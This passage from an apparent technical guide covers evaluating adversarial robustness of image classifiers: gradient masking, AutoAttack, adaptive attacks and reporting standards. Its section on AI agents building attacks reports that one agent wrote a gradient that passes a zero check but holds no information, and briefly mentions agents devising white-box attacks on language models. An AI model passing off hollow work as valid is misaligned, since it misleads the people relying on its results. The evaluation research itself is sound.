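FGSM with a random start collapsed on CIFAR-100 with the usual step of 1.25ε, but a step of ε gave 23.78% robust accuracy. ZeroGrad avoided the collapse with almost no extra computation. Two-step PGD was more robust on all three datasets and took less time than MultiGrad or GradAlign, although MultiGrad can compute its gradients in parallel. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two-step PGD can also collapse at larger values of ε.

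ZeroGrad and MultiGrad kept 43.48% and 44.39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, so most of their measured robustness was real. ZeroGrad's result on SVHN is less reassuring, since it had to remove 70% of the gradient components and its accuracy fell from 39.42% under PGD to 30.07% under AutoAttack. MultiGrad's accuracy on SVHN fell less, from 43.66% to 38.20%.

### Preventing the collapse in 2025 and 2026

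Researchers have since proposed more remedies but have not established the cause. *SORA* (2026) surveys methods that add noise, penalise abnormal training examples, adapt the step size or reuse perturbations from earlier in training. One method from 2025 chooses each image's step size based on how similar the random noise is to the gradient direction. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) provides a common framework for comparing such methods.

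*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed model has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a model learns to respond to a planted pattern. On this view, the FGSM perturbation acts as the pattern. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to the weights, as Golgooni and colleagues did.

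The collapse is easy to detect whatever its cause. Wong and colleagues run five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images after each epoch and stop if accuracy suddenly drops. Stopping saves much of the robustness but can reduce clean accuracy. In their runs that started the attack from the clean image, clean accuracy was 71% with early stopping and 85% without it. A random start alone is not enough to prevent the collapse, so a sensible approach today is to use GradAlign, N-FGSM or a few PGD steps, and to keep the PGD check in case prevention fails.

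### Label smoothing with single-step training

A check with ordinary PGD can fail if the model was trained with label smoothing. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Guidance Through Surrogate* with Mask-AT, a deliberately misleading training method. It adds large uniform noise to each image, takes one FGSM step, clips the result to the perturbation budget and trains on smoothed labels. With the strongest smoothing they used on CIFAR-10, the target probability is 0.25 for the correct class and 0.083 for each wrong class.

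Without smoothing, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. With the strongest smoothing it had about 75%. Naseer and colleagues then attacked larger networks with a budget of 8/255. All the models in this table used smoothed labels, and accuracy is in per cent:

| Training method and dataset | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | G-PGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-AT, CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 72.9 | 64.6 | 29.7 |
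| Mask-AT, CIFAR-100 | 74.2 | 39.5 | 25.2 | 1.6 |
| Feature Scatter, CIFAR-100 | 74.7 | 42.0 | 24.6 | 1.1 |
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 86.2 | 46.8 | 45.8 | 44.7 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 86.0 | 53.1 | 52.0 | 51.9 |

G-PGA is a guided attack that uses a second model with reliable gradients. At each step, its loss pushes the target model's logits away from their values on the clean image and towards the second model's logits. The loss also divides the target's logits by their norm and weights them by the second model's logits before computing cross-entropy. PGD ran for 100 steps and G-PGA for 50. The Mask-AT model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.7% after 20 steps of G-PGA to 29.7% after 50, and was still falling when the attack stopped, so its true robustness may be lower.

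Naseer and colleagues attribute the masking to weaker gradients during training, which smooth the loss only close to the training images. Saturation is not the cause, because a model that exactly matches its smoothed targets still has a large cross-entropy gradient at the correct class's logit, 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The gradient at each of the other nine logits is 0.083, so the attack pushes towards all the wrong classes equally instead of concentrating on the easiest one. This may explain part of the margin loss's advantage.

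Changing the attack's loss can sometimes make a second model unnecessary. Auto-PGD reduced Feature Scatter's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 44.8% with cross-entropy and to 3.0% with DLR, so it makes sense to try another loss before building a guided attack. In training, the remedy is to use label smoothing only with a multi-step attack. The last two rows of the table show little masking, although smoothing did not make TRADES more robust. Its accuracy under G-PGA was 52.8% without smoothing and 51.9% with it.

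### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect a model. The usual training method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a maximum norm C, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC. Tursynbek and colleagues reported that some settings also seemed to improve robustness to gradient attacks.

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, tested that finding on two small MNIST networks. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images per model. On one network, with σ of 2 or 3 and C = 10, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about 10 steps and never reached 100%, even with an L∞ budget of 0.3. They then used the Boundary Attack, which sees only predicted labels and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. They also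 measured how large an L2 perturbation Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to succeed on every image. Results for this network included:

| Training | Boundary Attack success, L2 budget of 1 | Perturbation needed by Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 19.1% | 1.20 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 21.6% | 1.37 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 86.9% | 0.45 |
| σ = 2, C = 10 | 98.3% | 0.29 |
| σ = 3, C = 10 | 93.6% | 0.50 |
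| σ = 2, C = 7, 20 epochs | 82.7% | 1.82 |

The settings that made PGD stall produced some of the most vulnerable models. The PGD and Boundary Attack budgets use different norms, so their success rates are not directly comparable, but the Boundary Attack's own success rate rose from 19.1% to 98.3%.

Boenisch and colleagues chose the setting in the last row to provoke masking. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a larger perturbation there than on the model without privacy, which would suggest greater robustness, but the Boundary Attack succeeded more than four times as often. Most of the model's gradient values were zero, and the rest were extremely large. These values came from the network's layers, not the input pixels, so they support the diagnosis of masking but do not prove that the input gradient was zero.

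The second network, based on LeNet, showed no such plateau under PGD, so the architecture matters as well as the privacy settings. Boenisch and colleagues suggest penalising large gradients or replacing the usual activation functions with sigmoids, but they tested neither. Sigmoids might also saturate and mask the gradient in another way. A small clipping norm was safer in their experiments. With C = 1, the Boundary Attack succeeded only slightly more often than on the model without privacy.

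### Unstable runs of TRADES

TRADES trains with a ten-step attack, yet it can still mask gradients. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255. Two runs with identical settings and different random seeds gave these accuracies:

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
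|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable run had higher accuracy on clean images and under PGD but was only half as robust under AutoAttack. The common practice of choosing the model with the highest PGD accuracy would therefore favour the model with masked gradients.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. The main influences were the batch size and β, the weight of the penalty that keeps the outputs on clean and perturbed images similar. At a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs out of ten was:

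| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 3 and a batch size of 128, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 reduced the count from ten to zero. The problem was rarer on CIFAR-10, where one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none were at higher values of β.

During the unstable periods, accuracy on the perturbed training images sometimes exceeded accuracy on the clean ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to TRADES's own attack. Some runs recovered by themselves after an unusually large weight update, and the proposed remedy tries to trigger such an update. After each epoch, it measures how far PGD is from convergence using the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If g is the gradient at the attack's final point x_adv, then for an L∞ budget

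FOSC = ε(|g₁| + … + |g_n|) − g · (x_adv − x)

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) measures the extra loss that the attack could still gain if the gradient stayed constant. If FOSC exceeds a threshold, the method adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. This noise is at least 100 times larger than the noise TRADES uses to start its attack. The method also does not select a model whose FOSC is too high.

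With the same seeds as the unstable runs, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% of regular runs. Accuracy under PGD fell from 27.63% to 24.50%, as expected when masking disappears. However, FOSC, like Pintor and colleagues' measure of incomplete optimisation, is zero both when the attack has converged and when the gradient has vanished, so anyone using it to monitor training should also log the size of the gradient and run Square Attack on the model before selecting it.

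## Combining attacks and reporting robust accuracy

After repairing the gradient, changing the loss and running a gradient-free attack, a tester has several accuracy figures for the same model. The tester should report the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack, which can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack.

### Counting image by image

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images correctly before any attack. PGD with cross-entropy breaks 300 of them, PGD with the margin loss breaks 450, and Square Attack breaks 350. The strongest single attack leaves 55% of these images correctly classified. But together the three attacks break 520 different images, so robust accuracy on this set is at most 48%. An attacker who knows the model can run all three attacks on each image and use whichever works.

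The tester can't calculate the combined total of 520 from the three separate totals. If the 450 included every image that the other two attacks broke, the combined total would be 450. If the attacks overlapped as little as possible, they would have broken all 1,000 images. The separate totals are therefore consistent with any robust accuracy from 0% to 55%. The tester has to run every attack on the same images with the same budget and record which attacks succeeded on each image.

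Robust accuracy also depends on which images are included in the denominator. If the test set contained another 100 images that the model misclassified without an attack, those count as failures, so robust accuracy on the whole set is at most 480 out of 1,100, or 43.6%.

Random models need a different rule, because counting any single error as a successful attack would understate their robustness. Croce and Hein evaluated such models five times and, for each image, used the attack that did best on average.

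### AutoAttack's four components

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, applies this image-by-image count to four attacks with fixed settings. Two of them use Auto-PGD, which starts with a step of 2ε and can halve it at fixed checkpoints (steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of a 100-step run). It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. It then continues from the best point so far. If the gradient is zero, the image never moves, and Auto-PGD keeps halving the step without effect.

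Croce and Hein tested the suite on 49 deterministic models from published defences. The last two columns show how each component did by itself:

| Component | Standard settings | Models on which it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper | Largest shortfall behind the best component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | One run of 100 steps | 21 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 100 steps towards each of 9 classes | 45 | Under 12 points |
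| FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation | 100 steps towards each of 9 classes | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 17 | 70 points |

Together, the four attacks in AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 models, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. For the remaining model, accuracy was 0.03 points higher under AutoAttack than under a PGD attack with 180 restarts.

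The components cover different causes of a lost gradient. DLR and FAB work from the logits, so a saturated softmax does not stop them. If the logits themselves have no gradient, only Square Attack can still make progress. Four CIFAR-10 models show how much the combination contributes (accuracy in per cent, L∞ budget of 0.031 or 8/255):

| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
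|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |

On TRADES, of 10,000 images, the other three attacks broke only two that targeted DLR had missed. On the bilateral model, the other three broke 184 images that FAB had missed. On k-winners-take-all, FAB broke no images. When the combined robust accuracy is well below that of the best single attack, each attack is missing images that another can break, and a fifth attack would probably find more.

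Targeted DLR alone would have been almost enough on the TRADES model. Square Attack still belongs in a test of an unfamiliar defence, because it is not yet known whether the defence's gradients are reliable.

### Versions and warnings

AutoAttack's documentation by Croce and Hein describes three main versions. The standard version contains the four attacks in the table. The "plus" version adds untargeted runs of Auto-PGD and FAB with five restarts each. The "rand" version, for random models, runs only Auto-PGD with each of the two losses, so it contains no gradient-free attack. It averages 20 gradients per step.

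The normal mode runs the attacks in sequence and gives the model's accuracy against all of them combined. Another mode runs every attack on all the images and returns the adversarial examples from each attack. A tester needs the second mode to see whether Square Attack succeeds on images where the gradient attacks fail.

The software expects logits. If a model returns softmax probabilities instead, DLR no longer protects against saturation. When the probabilities round to 1, 0 and 0, DLR equals −1 and the gradient through the softmax is zero.

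Since September 2021, AutoAttack has automatically checked for cases where its standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. One check detects randomized models and recommends the "rand" version, but Boytsov and colleagues, who encountered this case, say the warning is easy to miss. Testers should count the images with a zero gradient themselves, for each loss, instead of relying on a warning.

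### A defence that AutoAttack could not break

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe a model that defeats both the gradient attacks and Square Attack. They placed a small denoising front end before an ordinary classifier. The front end consists of convolutional layers with a skip connection around them, so it is fully differentiable. They froze the classifier and adversarially trained the front end for at most one epoch, with a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶. After training, the front end still returned almost the same image it received, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

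They then built random ensembles that pick one of three such models for every query. The results for ResNet-18 classifiers without adversarial training, on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, separate the effects of the front end and the randomness. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | PGD that bypasses the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91 | 0 | 1 | No front end |
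| One network with a front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Random choice of three networks | 92 | 2 | 76 | No front end |
| Random choice of three, each with a front end | 91 | 89 | 74 | 3 |

Combining the front end with random selection among the three networks stops both PGD and Square Attack. The front end alone stops PGD but not Square Attack. Random selection alone stops Square Attack, because a better result may come from a different network rather than from the change to the input. It barely affects PGD, because the networks share an architecture and the same adversarial examples fool them all.

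The largest gap appeared when the classifiers behind the front ends had been through adversarial training. Boytsov and colleagues attacked these ensembles with the "rand" version of AutoAttack and added Square Attack, but left out FAB. Their adaptive attack ran Auto-PGD on the classifiers without the front ends, then tested the resulting images on the full model. This works because the front end barely changes its input. Accuracy, again with an attack budget of 8/255, was:

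| Budget in the classifiers' training | No attack | Auto-PGD with averaged gradients | Adding Square Attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

For the first ensemble, the 99% confidence intervals are 90.8% ± 2.5 points and 18.2% ± 3.6 points, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. AutoAttack also ranked the three ensembles in the reverse order of the adaptive attack, so someone choosing a model by its AutoAttack result would have picked the one that the adaptive attack broke most often.

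Checking for zero gradients would not have exposed the fault. Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients through 50 steps of PGD on models with a ResNet-152 classifier. They found no infinite or NaN values, and only 10–30% of the components were smaller than 0.01 in absolute value. The gradients had not vanished, but they did not guide the attack well. Other standard tests did show signs of a problem. Accuracy stayed above zero even with a budget of 1, which allows any image, and the gradient-free Square Attack beat the gradient attacks on single models. The headline result was also suspicious, since the best CIFAR-10 model on the public RobustBench leaderboard had 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack.

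AutoAttack can attack a random ensemble effectively if the ensemble's gradients are informative. As a control, Boytsov and colleagues randomly combined three adversarially trained networks with different architectures and no front ends. Ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 64–67%, because examples made for one architecture often failed to fool another. AutoAttack, which averages gradients over the random choices, reduced it to 29–47%, slightly below the networks' average accuracy when PGD attacked each one separately.

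Croce and Hein designed the suite so that at least one component would work when others failed. That was true of the deterministic models they tested, but a defence can make all the components fail at once, even without rounding or any other obvious obstacle. They recommend the suite only as a minimum test.

A model can also be random by accident. PyTorch models left in training mode keep dropout active, which randomly switches off some of their units. A tester should therefore classify the same images twice before choosing a version of AutoAttack.

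### Designing an attack for one defence

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen defences published at leading conferences. Nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how the new defence differed. Existing techniques were enough to break all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues attribute the problem to how researchers design their tests.

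They began each case by reading the paper and the code for reasons why the original evaluation might have failed. They then wrote a loss to match the suspected weakness, chose a method to optimise it, and revised both after each attempt. Their main advice is to stay as close as possible to plain gradient descent and add complexity only when a simpler attack fails, because failures of a simple attack are easier to diagnose. They also recommend:

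- attacking the whole defence, including any preprocessing, and avoiding extra loss terms that aren't needed;
- finding the one or two components on which a complicated defence depends, and concentrating on those;
- changing the goal if that makes the search easier, for example by targeting a class or imitating the internal features of an image from another class;
- choosing a loss whose higher values always mean a stronger attack;
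- trying other optimisers, including gradient-free ones, on the same loss;
- using a strong adaptive attack to make the training examples if the defence includes adversarial training.

A loss can violate the fourth rule even if its gradient is perfect. Suppose a defence combines a classifier with a detector of adversarial inputs. Let m be the classifier's margin, positive when the predicted class is wrong, and let s be positive when the detector accepts the image. An attack has to make both positive. But the loss m + s is higher for m = 10 and s = −3, where the detector rejects the image, than for m = 1 and s = 1, where the attack succeeds. Maximising the smaller of m and s avoids this problem, because that value is positive exactly when the attack succeeds.

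The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so a tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept and make the prediction jump. The gradient is usually not zero, but it describes the model only within the small region where the same outputs are kept.

A one-dimensional loss shows why that matters. Suppose the loss falls with a slope of −5 over each interval of 0.1 and then jumps up by 0.6. It falls by 0.5 over each interval, so the net rise is 0.1 per interval, or 1 per unit of distance. The gradient is −5 wherever it exists, so a gradient attack moves in the wrong direction. Averaging the gradient over many nearby points does not help, because it is −5 at all of them. The difference between the losses at two points one unit apart is +1, which gives the right direction because it includes the jumps.

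The adaptive attack on k-winners-take-all uses the same idea. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients* describes the attack as computing finite-difference estimates from points sampled around the image and following their average instead of the model's own gradient. AutoAttack had left the defence with 18.50% accuracy, and Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0%.

### AI agents that build attacks

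Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no one can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. Researchers can now test that claim with AI agents, which can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 51 implementations of published image defences whose original code they could still run. They added 24 short, readable implementations of known defences from a self-study course. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. An attack counts as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy.

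The agent works in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the first version of the study, got this far on the 51 published implementations:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the model on an image tensor | 31 |
| Make the model differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working PGD attack | 11 |

Of the 20 defences lost after the first stage, nine were lost because the agent could not make them differentiable, and another nine because the gradient did not give a useful direction. Most of the first nine contained an operation with no obvious differentiable replacement. In one case, an agent wrapped the whole operation in a block and wrote a gradient for it that returned the sum of the input pixels. That gradient passes a check for zeros but contains no information about the classifier. When PGD could take steps but in the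 wrong direction, the agent never found the fix. Old software was another obstacle, since no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow.

Results improved within months. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published implementations and 79% of the course versions, and combining several agents raised this to 37% and 87%. These are 2025 models, so current agents probably do considerably better. The 2020 conclusion still holds for a fixed suite such as AutoAttack, but agents have automatically broken more than a third of the published implementations.

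These percentages are harder to interpret because the benchmark counts a defence as broken once its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. A defence with 90% clean accuracy counts as broken at 44%, although a better attack might reduce it to 0%. A defence with real robustness may never fall below half its clean accuracy, so even a perfect attacker might not reach 100% on the benchmark.

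Agents have also started to improve the attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. For image classifiers, adding an agent's attack to an evaluation is cheap. In the first AutoAdvExBench study, it cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. The tester should save the images the attack produces and check them with separate code, using the original model and perturbation budget.

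### What to report

A reader can judge a robust accuracy only by knowing what the attacks did. The example entries below continue the case of the 1,000 correctly classified images:

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Norm and ε | L∞, 8/255 |
| Loss | Every loss, including any rescaling of the logits | Cross-entropy; margin |
| Precision | Number format of the model and the loss | 32-bit for both |
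| Starts | Type of start and number of restarts | Uniform random start, 20 runs per loss |
| Steps | Number and size | 100 steps of 2/255 |
| Zero gradients | Share of images with an all-zero gradient at the first step, and share that never had another | Cross-entropy: 41% and 38%; margin: none |
| Fallback | Images that used it, share of steps that were random, and successes before any gradient step | Cross-entropy: 410 images, 39% of steps, 12 successes; margin: none |
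| Gradient-free attack | Queries, images broken, and how many of them the gradient attacks missed | Square Attack, 5,000 queries: 350 broken, 60 of them missed by PGD |
| Randomness | Gradients averaged per step and repeated classifications | None; the model is deterministic |
| Adaptive attack | The component it targets, and the attempts that failed | Not yet run |
| Combined result | Images that survived every attack, with the denominator | At most 480 of 1,000 |

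The report should also give the random seeds and include the saved adversarial images, so that others can check the successes without repeating the search. For a sample of 1,000 images, the 48% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. That margin accounts only for the choice of images, not for adversarial examples that all the attacks missed.

When the evaluation may stop depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to refute a claim of 60% robust accuracy can stop once the combined figure is clearly below 60%. Someone who wants to support a claim should continue until:

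1. every image has faced an attack with a usable gradient, or the tester has explained why none exists and used an approximation or a gradient-free attack instead;
2. doubling the steps and the restarts breaks almost no further images, by a threshold set in advance, such as 5 in 1,000;
3. a gradient-free attack, with enough queries to succeed on a comparable model, breaks almost no images that the gradient attacks missed;
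4. an attack without a perturbation limit succeeds on every image;
5. at least one adaptive attack has targeted each component that could block the gradient or add randomness.

The example fails the third and fifth conditions. Square Attack succeeded on 60 images where 40 runs of PGD had failed, although the margin loss never had a zero gradient. The next step is to examine the direction of that gradient on those 60 images and design an attack that accounts for whatever makes it unreliable.
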